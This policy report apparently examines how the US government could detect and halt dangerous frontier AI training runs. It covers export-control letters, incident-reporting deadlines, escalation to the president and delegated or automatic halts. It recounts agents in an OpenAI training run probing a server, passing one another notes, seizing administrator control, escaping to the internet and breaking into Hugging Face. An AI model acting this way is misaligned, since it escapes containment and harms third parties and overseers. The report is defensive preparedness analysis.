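On the day Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, its new flagship model. The company had planned to release it to everyone. At the government's request, it first released the model only to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. OpenAI complied but said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default."

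CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and the model became public two days later. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies." OpenAI complied with a request made two weeks after the Anthropic letter, and is not reported to have received a similar letter itself.

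The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The critics' term "de facto licensing" seems a fair description of the summer of 2026. A licence is a permission that someone must have before acting, with a penalty for going ahead without it. Anthropic was under such a requirement with respect to foreigners for 18 days. OpenAI's case is less clear, since it agreed to a request. But Kessler warned a House committee in July that companies that skip the voluntary pathway now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models, as S&P Global (2026) reported. That warning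 is hard to reconcile with the claim that the decision rests entirely with the companies.

The administration says it had to act quickly against a company that would not listen. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official as saying that "export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours." Kessler also told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." A published threshold would also have drawbacks, since it would show adversaries which capabilities worry the government and would probably be out of date within months.

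Critics fear that a president could abuse such discretion. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes hypothetical cases in which the Republican National Committee gets an advanced model before an election but the Democratic National Committee does not, or a president holds back one company's model but allows one from a rival in which his family has invested. Without published rules, he could do either in secret. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

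The two sides agree more about the power itself than this suggests. The Center accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model, and Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. The two sides disagree mostly about whether to write the rules down beforehand, and the critics have the better case on that question. The benchmark can stay classified while the law states who decides, what they must find, how long an order lasts and how a company can challenge it, and such rules would not have delayed the letter of June 12.

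### Speed, authority and records

The government stopped the models about a day after Jassy's call and lifted the controls 18 days later. It moved quickly partly because it skipped the usual reviews. Kessler testified that an is-informed letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that this one had no interagency review. Anthropic also obeyed the order within five hours, although it thought the order mistaken and lawyers thought it doubtful. The company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public and was poorly placed for a long fight with Washington. A developer with less to lose might have kept its model running until a judge ruled.

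The episode was also poorly documented. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, while one source close to the company says only that the government did not object. It is unclear whether Jassy raised the jailbreak in passing, on a call about something else, or in response to an administration request for feedback. These details matter to a court, which would want to know what officials knew when they signed, and to whoever makes the next such decision. A dated log of the calls and evidence would have taken minutes to keep. Instead, six days after the shutdown, members of Congress had to ask Lutnick when the government first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and through what channel.

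## Getting a warning from the developer to the government

The White House learned of the Fable jailbreak in June 2026 because Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to officials there. No federal AI law requires a developer to report a dangerous training run, so the government still depends on someone choosing to report it. California does require developers to report some incidents, but its law did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for nearly two months before it realised that its own agents were responsible.

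### What each source can see

The developer has by far the best view of a training run. Its staff can read the logs, test each checkpoint and review records of what agents did. Nobody outside can do this without the company's permission. But no staff could read all of this material as it is produced. When OpenAI investigated the July incident, it searched millions of its models' attempts at tasks for misbehavior. Developers therefore rely on automated monitors, and somebody has to understand what the monitors flag.

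Government testers usually see a model in the last month before its release, when its training is mostly over. They may never see a model that the company does not intend to release, such as the internal research prototype that did most of the damage in July.

Independent auditors can see more if the developer gives them access. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' behavior, but only after the incident. The proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the largest developers retain a licensed verification organisation with access to their records, staff and systems. The organisation's regular reports could be six months apart, but it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

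Cloud providers know how many chips a customer is using, how much power they draw and how much data leaves the building. That is enough to show that a very large run is under way, but not what the model is learning. Unusual outgoing traffic might reveal agents that had reached the internet.

Victims see the damage but not its source. On July 16 Hugging Face described an intrusion of more than 17,000 automated actions and wrote that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting, according to KQED. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. If the only sign of danger is a bad test result, there is no victim to report it.

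Intelligence agencies are most useful when someone steals a model, because they already watch the foreign services most likely to try, and they might learn of a theft before the developer does. They are much less likely to notice trouble in an American company's own training run, because the law restricts their spying on Americans.

That leaves the developer's employees, who may know that their managers are ignoring a problem. Only they have both inside knowledge and a reason to bypass the company, but they may lose their jobs for speaking up.

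### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, allows a fairly exact timeline:

- **May 8–26.** During training runs, agents faced tasks that they could not complete without files from the internet. They probed an internal server that supplied them with software, started leaving one another notes on it, and by May 26 had used it to get online. An internal team noticed some of this.
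- **June 27.** A security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking a test of hacking skills, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **July 5.** The server had crashed the night before. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7.
- **July 8–13.** Agents got online again by a different route. From July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of material that would help them with the test.
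- **July 16–17.** Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
- **July 19–20.** Another alert went off, and about five and a half hours later OpenAI began stopping the test. The next day its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.
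- **July 21.** OpenAI told the public.
- **July 25.** OpenAI stopped all training of the prototype and of models derived from it.

The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." That seems too lenient, because by July 5 it knew of a serious compromise inside its research systems, and two days later it restarted the same kind of test. The people in charge of incident response did not realize at the time that the agents were communicating with one another.

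The government became involved late. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after the FBI had heard about the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The FBI presumably heard about it from Hugging Face, in which case it would have been looking for a hacker, not a test in another company's data centre. OpenAI's table of key events gives times to the minute but has no entry for telling a government agency.

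On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, Rozen reported for Reuters. On July 31, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for their own briefing, in a letter released by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). None of these officials is known to have ordered anything. By the time the White House official spoke, OpenAI had shut down the jobs running on that family of models.

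### Reporting deadlines in law and in proposals

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the main American reporting law in force. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and so has Illinois, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay," and a voluntary code of practice gives deadlines in days. Three House bills would create federal deadlines: the FRONTIER Act, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

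| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Who receives the report | Models not yet released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another public safety authority | Yes, but few incidents qualify |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, in principle |
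| EU code of practice | Voluntary, backed by a binding duty to report | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | Doubtful if the model never goes on the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; for the 24-hour report, law enforcement | Yes |
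| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposal | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, if Commerce designates the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security | Generally no |

Two of these regimes also give officials some information before anything goes wrong. European law requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, so the notice may arrive during the training run. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries every three months. Quarterly summaries would be too infrequent to warn officials of an emergency, but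 officials would at least learn from them that a powerful unreleased model exists.

### The July incident measured against the deadlines

California's law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the July incident. It counts a theft of weights or a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody at Hugging Face was hurt. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold." According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and the law did not require reports of those either.

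The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so a loss of control would be reportable even if it did no harm. The deadline would depend on when the company had enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. If OpenAI reached that point on July 20, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, the report would have been due on July 23, two days after the incident became public. If it reached that point on July 5, when responders found the compromised server, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. An official who read the report on July 8 might have asked why the tests had resumed.

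OpenAI would have had a decent argument for the later date, because the bill doesn't define loss of control and the company had taken the server offline within hours. That ambiguity is the best reason for the bill to define the term. A workable definition would cover any model that gains access or privileges its developer did not give it, even if the developer has since fixed the vulnerability.

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the same two starting points give July 27 and July 12, and the second date falls in the middle of the break-in. The bill does list unauthorised access to systems as reportable. It excludes behavior that a developer's test was designed to elicit, but that exclusion probably would not have applied, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a sealed environment, not escape from it.

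The AI Kill Switch Act is the weakest on this point. It covers only systems offered to third parties, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents were inside another company's network, but the drafters should settle that question in the bill. The sponsors cited the OpenAI incident when they introduced the bill, but its text is dated July 13, before anyone outside the companies knew about the incident, which may explain the mismatch.

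OpenAI and some elected officials have since tried to close these gaps. OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants the bill to include language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

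### Would lower thresholds flood the government?

A low threshold could produce more reports than anyone can read. Models in training constantly try shortcuts, and many probe the limits of their test environments. If each attempt counted, a single developer might owe thousands of reports a week, and the officials receiving them would soon stop paying attention. A company might prefer this, because it could later say truthfully that it had reported the incident that mattered. If developers must report only what they know about, they also have a reason not to look very hard.

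This is a good reason not to require a report of every attempt, but it does little to justify waiting until somebody is hurt. A rule could require a report only when a model gains access it was not given. Under that rule, OpenAI would have made perhaps four reports between May and July, and any of the first three might have helped. Only a handful of companies train models at this scale. For comparison, NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and its analysts pick out the urgent ones.

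The urgent reports should also be short. A phone call on the first day saying that agents have taken over a server, with details to follow, is more useful than a polished report on the fifteenth day. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets developers file with incomplete facts and add to them later. It also addresses part of the incentive problem, because the government could not use a report as evidence against the company that filed it or as grounds for regulating that company. Officials could still use the information to prevent a risk to public safety, so a report could presumably support a halt.

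### Why a report may stop at a desk

Even if the developer reports on time, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the report, has no power to halt a training run. The office may pass the report to the governor or the federal government but does not have to, and it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

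The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap within a single department. Developers would report to the Under Secretary, who must review each report. Only the Secretary could order a halt, but the Under Secretary would not have to pass any report on. The only compulsory route to the Secretary is the verification organisation's 72-hour referral, which covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller company could lose control of an equally dangerous model, and its report might be left waiting with the Under Secretary.

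The AI Incident Reporting Act would require Commerce to notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, none of whom can order a halt, within 48 hours when a report involves imminent or continuing harm. Commerce could also notify the president, the FBI or Homeland Security, but it would not have to.

Officials also need to be able to ask questions, because a first report will probably lack detail. The FRONTIER Act requires it to contain little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power to get the rest. For the very largest developers, the Under Secretary could order a special assessment by an outside verifier, which would be useful but not quick. The other two bills include subpoena power, although the AI Incident Reporting Act provides it for checking compliance with the reporting rules.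 Until December 11, Commerce could also try to get information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

None of the three bills requires the government to have anyone on duty on weekends to take a developer's warning. June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, and July 5 was part of the Independence Day weekend. The July 19 alert came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register three named contacts, so that officials know whom to call. It should also require the government to register three contacts for developers to call.

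### Whistleblowers

If a company won't report a danger, an employee can, but the law doesn't protect every employee who does. SB 53 bars large developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who warn the state attorney general or a federal authority of a catastrophic danger, and it requires those companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who finds an alarming log while fixing something else may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and a dangerous training run may be legal.

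It is unclear whether the OpenAI team that noticed agents getting online in May would have qualified. That would have depended on its members' duties and on whether they could reasonably have believed at the time that the danger was catastrophic.

The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a developer's employees, file a confidential report with Commerce. But it would not stop the developer from firing employees who do so. The bill grew out of a discussion draft that had a whole title on whistleblowers, and restoring that title would be one of the easiest improvements to make. Employees will rarely be the fastest source, since most people take days or weeks to decide to risk their careers, but they may be the only source when a company has decided to keep quiet.

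### Earlier proposals for preparedness

Researchers had described most of these problems before 2026. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues asked whether the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three emergencies: a model escaping control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users getting past a released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They found gaps in the government's readiness even though President Biden's reporting order was still in force. Without that order, the government had less information at the start of summer 2026 than they had assumed.

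*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Europe report by Somani and colleagues (2025), called for governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control and which warning signs to look for. It also called for them to plan in advance how to escalate a warning, who must receive it, and how to contain a system.

OpenAI's experience supports this advice. Its monitors worked on June 27 and again on July 5, but its staff had no shared rule for what an alert meant or who should decide whether to stop. The company now says it is writing one, with severity levels that trigger escalation and named people who can pause or terminate a run. A federal duty officer who took the company's call would need an equivalent rule, starting with whom to contact, even at night.

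## The route from an agency to the president

No published federal plan sets out how a duty officer who takes a developer's call can get a decision from the president. The officer would have to rely on two systems designed for other purposes: the committees of the National Security Council, which mostly make policy, and the 2016 arrangements for large cyberattacks. Either can work within hours if senior officials press for a decision, but neither establishes which agency is in charge when the danger comes from an American company's own model.

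The law does not always require the president's approval. The Commerce Secretary can sign an export-control letter or a Defense Production Act order alone, but in June 2026 Secretary Lutnick phoned Anthropic at Trump's direction. Few cabinet secretaries would want to stop one of the country's most valuable companies without asking first, so realistic planners have to assume that the question will reach the president.

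### From the duty desk to the Oval Office

The White House memorandum *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), which President Trump issued on his first day back in office, sets out the current structure from the council's staff upward. Each agency sets its own process below that level.

| Level | What it decides | Normal pace | Crisis pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency duty officer | Whom to wake | Hours | Minutes |
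| Agency head | Whether to use the agency's own powers or ask the White House | Days | 1–2 hours |
| Council staff, with assistant secretaries | Nothing final; they prepare options | Weeks | 1–2 hours, unless officials skip it |
| Deputies Committee (the departments' second-in-commands) | Whether the analysis is ready, and some lesser disputes | A week or two | 1–3 hours |
| Principals Committee (cabinet members) | Matters that one member already has power to decide, or on which all agree | Weeks | 1–3 hours |
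| President | Everything else | Days | Under an hour, once reached |

The times are rough estimates, because the memorandum sets no timetable for a crisis. One point of comparison is June 2026, when about a day passed between the Amazon chief executive's call and the letter to Anthropic. That was on an ordinary working Friday, with most of the senior people in Washington.

The principals can settle a matter without the president if a statute, or the president, has already given one of them the power to decide it. Otherwise they need consensus, meaning every voting official either backs the same option or formally abstains. A single objector can send the question to the president. This rule is sensible for a trade dispute, but in an emergency it lets any department with a seat delay the decision by forcing another meeting.

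The council's membership is also poorly suited to an AI emergency. The Secretary of Commerce, who holds most of the usable legal powers, is not a listed member. The Secretary of Homeland Security is a member only when the council meets as the Homeland Security Council, with the homeland security adviser in place of the national security adviser. The two advisers are supposed to agree in advance which topics belong to which body. If they have not discussed which body would handle a runaway training run, they will have to do so during one. The Secretary of Commerce would probably attend, since either adviser can invite any senior official, but someone would have to remember to arrange the invitation.

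### The arrangements for large cyberattacks

The nearest thing to an emergency plan is Presidential Policy Directive 41, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, which President Obama issued in July 2016. It divides the federal response by task. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads "threat response," which means investigating the attack and disrupting whoever is behind it. Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, leads "asset response," which means helping victims protect their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

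Agencies rate each incident on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 3 ("high") means demonstrable harm to public safety, the economy or national security is likely. Incidents at level 3 or above count as "significant." Level 5 ("emergency") means an imminent threat to lives, government stability or wide-scale essential services.

The agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a significant incident. The deputies, the principals, or two of the agencies that normally take part can call for one. One formed in December 2020, after Russian spies got into federal networks through a SolarWinds software update. The group shares information, sets priorities and keeps public statements consistent, but it gains no new legal powers and cannot order a company to do anything.

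Most of this still seems to be in force. No president appears to have revoked the directive, and in August 2025 CISA's website still listed the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which puts the directive into practice, as current. But the directive's annex, the White House's *Federal Government Coordination Architecture for Significant Cyber Incidents*, gives day-to-day coordination to a Cyber Response Group under the president's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor." The White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018, and Trump's 2025 memorandum overrides older directives on the council's organisation wherever they conflict with it. It is hard to tell from public documents who would chair the group now. CISA released a draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* for public comment in 2024, but no final version seems to have followed.

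These arrangements would cover only some AI incidents. The directive defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers computers, networks or the information on them. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition, and so would a theft of weights. A test result showing that a model can help a novice make a pathogen does not, because no computer is in danger. Under the directive, federal responders also generally defer to the affected company about warning others. That is reasonable when the company is a victim, but in July the company with the most information to share was the source of the attack.

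Two newer initiatives could help pass on a warning, but neither is a plan for halting a model. A federal group announced in July 2026 brings AI developers together with providers of essential services to share information on software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In November, CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*. The Super Intelligence Force may produce a plan for halting a model. It adopted its charter on October 15 and asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects, including "model control and accountability," according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its 120 days end in mid-February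 2027. The voluntary framework that the administration has declined to publish might also contain such a plan, but a developer's night staff can't follow it if they haven't seen it.

### Who would claim the lead

Four parts of the government would have a good claim to handle the emergency. The Commerce Department has the strongest claim over the developer, because it administers export controls, has delegated production powers and runs the government's AI testing centre. CISA would claim the defence of any network the model's agents were attacking. The FBI would claim the investigation, and it can get warrants, which the others can't easily do. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen the model's weights or was steering the agents, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would claim the matter. The NSA would probably be involved anyway, since officials turned to it in June to check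 Amazon's findings.

Recent practice does not settle which route an agency would take to the president. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the response to Anthropic's Mythos model because the banks were worried. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke out, the White House named the president's science adviser as the official who had been briefed. In August, lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc," according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). In September, *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) asked for clear accountability. The president has since added the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (ABC News, 2026). The force therefore has a route to the president alongside the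 council's.

Several of the officials on this route have changed too. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, left in November after clashing with other officials over AI security (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*). The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, is filling in for him, and CISA still had no permanent head as of November 20 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*).

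Split leadership slows the response in two ways. First, each agency questions the developer separately, so the few engineers who could be containing the problem have to answer the same questions repeatedly. Second, the agencies want different things. The FBI may want to leave rogue AI agents running for some hours to trace the machines they have reached. An intelligence agency that is watching a thief may not want the thief to know. Commerce and CISA would usually want everything to stop. A lead agency would not remove these disagreements, but it could hear them once and then decide or escalate. The proposed FRONTIER Act would make Commerce the only agency that may restrict a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, which would settle which agency signs the order, but it doesn't set out how Commerce should work with the others.

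### What the president needs on one page

The memorandum requires the council's staff to give the president a "broad menu of operationally feasible options" and to report disagreements among his advisers accurately. If the decision is whether to halt a training run, the options and disagreements should fit on one page, because he may have to read them on a phone at any hour.

The page should start with what is known and separate observations from inferences. For example, "Agents from the run have opened connections to forty outside machines (developer's logs, 2 a.m.)" is an observation, while "They are copying themselves" may be a guess. The page should also include the biggest unknown and an estimate of how long it would take to resolve.

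Then come the options. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argued after the June shutdown that the government needs steps between those two extremes. For a training run they might look like this:

| Option | What it costs | Legal basis in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring, with government testers on site | Little; the danger continues | Developer's consent; section 705 of the Defense Production Act for information |
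| Cutting the cluster off from the internet | Some delay; no help if copies are already outside | Developer's consent; no clear power to compel |
| Locking down the weights | Foreign staff may lose access | Export-control letter, for transfers to foreigners only |
| Pausing the run for 72 hours | Roughly $14 million in idle chips, and some of the developer's lead | Defense Production Act, arguably |
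| Full stop to training, internal use and deployment | All of that, plus every customer who relies on the model | Weak, unless the agents are attacking others |

The $14 million estimate assumes 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. It leaves out the value of a delay to a competitor, which could be far greater. The estimate is still useful, because a president who hears only that a halt would be "enormously costly" can't weigh that cost against anything.

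The last item is the deadline for deciding, since each option stops working at some point. Pausing the run is of little use once the agents have copied themselves elsewhere, and locking down the weights is useless once they have been stolen. The page should give the best estimate of that deadline and state what will happen if the president does nothing before then. It should also give the hour at which any order would lapse, so that he knows the decision is not permanent.

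### An illustrative twelve hours

Suppose that at 10 p.m. Eastern time on a Saturday, a developer finds that agents in a reinforcement learning run have got online and are probing other companies' servers. The developer reports this but wants to keep the run going while it investigates. The example and all its times are invented.

| Hours | What happens | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The developer calls CISA, which has a 24-hour operations centre. The duty officer takes notes and alerts the FBI. | Reporting |
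| 1–3 | CISA looks for somebody at Commerce who can judge the claim. | Finding people |
| 3–5 | Commerce, the FBI and the NSA question the developer, at first separately. | Finding facts |
| 5–6 | The Commerce Secretary favours a pause. Lawyers look for a legal basis and ask Homeland Security for its determination. | Legal work |
| 6–7 | Council staff work out which adviser is responsible, and call the deputies. | Finding people |
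| 7–9 | The deputies meet. The FBI wants the agents left running while it traces them. Commerce disagrees. | Disagreement |
| 9–10 | The principals assemble. One is on a plane. | Finding people |
| 10–10½ | The principals split, so the question goes to the president. | Disagreement |
| 10½–11 | The president reads the page and chooses a 72-hour pause. | Decision |
| 11–12 | Lawyers finish the order, the Secretary signs it, and the developer receives it. | Legal work |

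The president's part takes half an hour of the twelve hours. Finding people takes four hours, disagreement takes two and a half, and legal work takes two. The time spent finding people is the easiest to reduce, since a list of names with a weekend rota would eliminate most of it at almost no cost. Lawyers could draft the order beforehand and leave blanks for the company and the date.

If the Commerce Secretary could decide without the White House, the five hours from hour 6 to hour 11 would disappear, and the order would go out at about hour 7. That is a strong argument for letting some officials act without White House approval. But the FBI used two of those hours to explain why it wanted the agents left alone, and it might have been right.

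### Absent officials, conflicted advisers and private calls

The committees can reach consensus without an unreachable cabinet member, because consensus requires only the voting officials who are present. The absence is a greater problem when the law requires that member's signature. Each department has an order of succession, but a deputy may not be sure that it applies when the secretary is only asleep in another time zone. The departments should settle in writing beforehand when a deputy may sign, and the president should name someone to make decisions when he cannot be reached for an hour or two.

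Secure communications can also fail. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reported that technology outages disrupted the NSA's classified communications network in autumn 2026. Officials saw no sign of a coordinated attack, but deputies who expect to meet over a secure link still need a backup way to meet and a version of the facts they can discuss on an ordinary phone.

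The president's advisers may have money at stake in a halt order. A federal criminal statute bars executive branch employees from taking part in a matter that affects their own finances. This clearly covers an order against one named company, whether the adviser owns shares in that company or in a competitor. The statute does not cover the president or vice president. Ethics lawyers can't resolve these conflicts overnight, so the White House would need to determine beforehand who must stay out of a decision about each major developer and who would replace them. The statute largely does not cover friendships or hopes of a future job, and the best protection against those is probably a written record of who advised what.

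An AI company executive may also phone the president directly. The heads of the AI companies know him personally, and he hosted several of them at the White House in late September 2026. Such a call can be useful, and the June warning about Fable reached the government in much this way. But the president may then hear the first account from someone with billions of dollars at stake in his decision. A developer could talk him out of a halt before his staff have finished their page, or a competitor could talk him into one.

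Staff at Commerce's testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This arrangement might get a technical warning to the West Wing sooner, but it would also make it harder for the president to know whether the assessment is the testers' own.

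Nobody can stop a president from taking an executive's call, but his staff can log it and ask the testers who are checking everyone else's claims to check the executive's too. If the executive is right about the facts, the delay should be perhaps half an hour.

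## Which officials should be able to act first

Letting the Commerce Secretary act alone would have saved five hours in the invented Saturday-night case, but the White House would not have heard the FBI's objection before the halt. Governments can assign the decision in three basic ways. The head of government can decide every halt, a named official can halt a run first and then report upward, or a trigger agreed in advance can stop the run automatically until someone allows it to resume.

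### Three designs

The case for leaving every halt to a president or prime minister rests mostly on legitimacy. A halt might make a company lose its lead, upset allies and affect competition with China, and only the head of government answers to voters for all of that. A developer is also less likely to defy a president than a little-known official. This arrangement usually fails through delay, because the leader is asleep or on a plane, or the leader's advisers disagree. Less obviously, it can also fail because officials lower down stop using their own judgement while they wait, or guess at what the leader wants.

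Delegated authority is faster because the official who first understands the technical facts can act without explaining them to several layers of superiors. But that official may know little about diplomacy or the wider economy, and so may act too hastily. They may also wait too long, because everyone would know whom to blame for an unnecessary halt, while few people would notice a decision to wait.

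An automatic halt is attractive because everyone knows the rule beforehand. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent. The 7 percent rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020. A similar rule for AI training might suspend a job whenever an agent opens a network connection that the developer has not approved. Because the halt is automatic, a chief executive cannot argue his way out of it and a president cannot apply it only to companies he dislikes. But a threshold covers only what its drafters foresaw and can measure, and there is no single public number for dangerous capabilities as there is for share prices. Engineers will also find a way around a threshold that is so low that it stops work every night.

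The value of an automatic halt depends heavily on who may lift it. A rule that paused testing on any security alert would have stopped OpenAI's agents on June 27, 2026, two weeks before they began breaking into Hugging Face. But the on-call staff saw no need to stop and would probably have lifted the pause within the hour.

### Clearing the sky on September 11, 2001

The best-known example of delegated authority is the grounding of American air traffic in 2001. Ben Sliney was a national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and September 11 was his first day in the job, according to Humphries's *Decisions Decisions*. At 9:42 a.m. his command centre learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Sliney ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport, which nobody had ever done before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, according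 to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) records that the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m. In New York, another manager, Mike McCormick, decided on his own to close the city's airspace, according to Embry-Riddle's *'What Do We Do Tomorrow?'*.

The same agency handled another decision that morning much worse. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighter jets to intercept the hijacked United Airlines Flight 93. The command centre replied that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, it asked FAA headquarters and was told that "everybody just left the room." Headquarters never asked the military for help, and the plane crashed at 10:03 after its passengers fought back.

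On September 11, 2001, the authority to shoot down hijacked airliners had to come from the highest level of government. Vice President Cheney gave it between 10:10 and 10:15, after Flight 93 had already crashed. The order reached the regional air defence centre at 10:31, but officers there did not understand how the pilots were supposed to act on it and did not pass it on. Meanwhile, the Secret Service had arranged for other fighters to take off, with permission to fire at the pilots' own discretion. The president and vice president did not know that these fighters were in the air.

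Officials at Sliney's level should not also have had the power to shoot planes down. At about 10:30, people in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked plane was only a few miles away, and Cheney again authorized shooting it down. It turned out to be a medical helicopter. An operations manager could order planes to land based on a television report because a plane that lands unnecessarily can take off again. Shooting down an airliner is irreversible, so taking longer to decide had some value.

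The September 11 order to land all aircraft differs from an order to halt an AI training run in the evidence available and the cooperation officials could expect. The attacks were on live television, while officials would probably learn of a dangerous training run from a phone call, if they were told at all. Pilots knew how to land and had every reason to obey. A developer may dispute an order to halt, and AI agents that have escaped cannot be relied on to follow one.

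### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

In 1979 and 1980, computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely reported Soviet attacks several times. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) takes its title from a call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. According to an account by the former defense secretary Robert Gates in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012), Brzezinski's military assistant woke him to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when he learned it was a false alarm.

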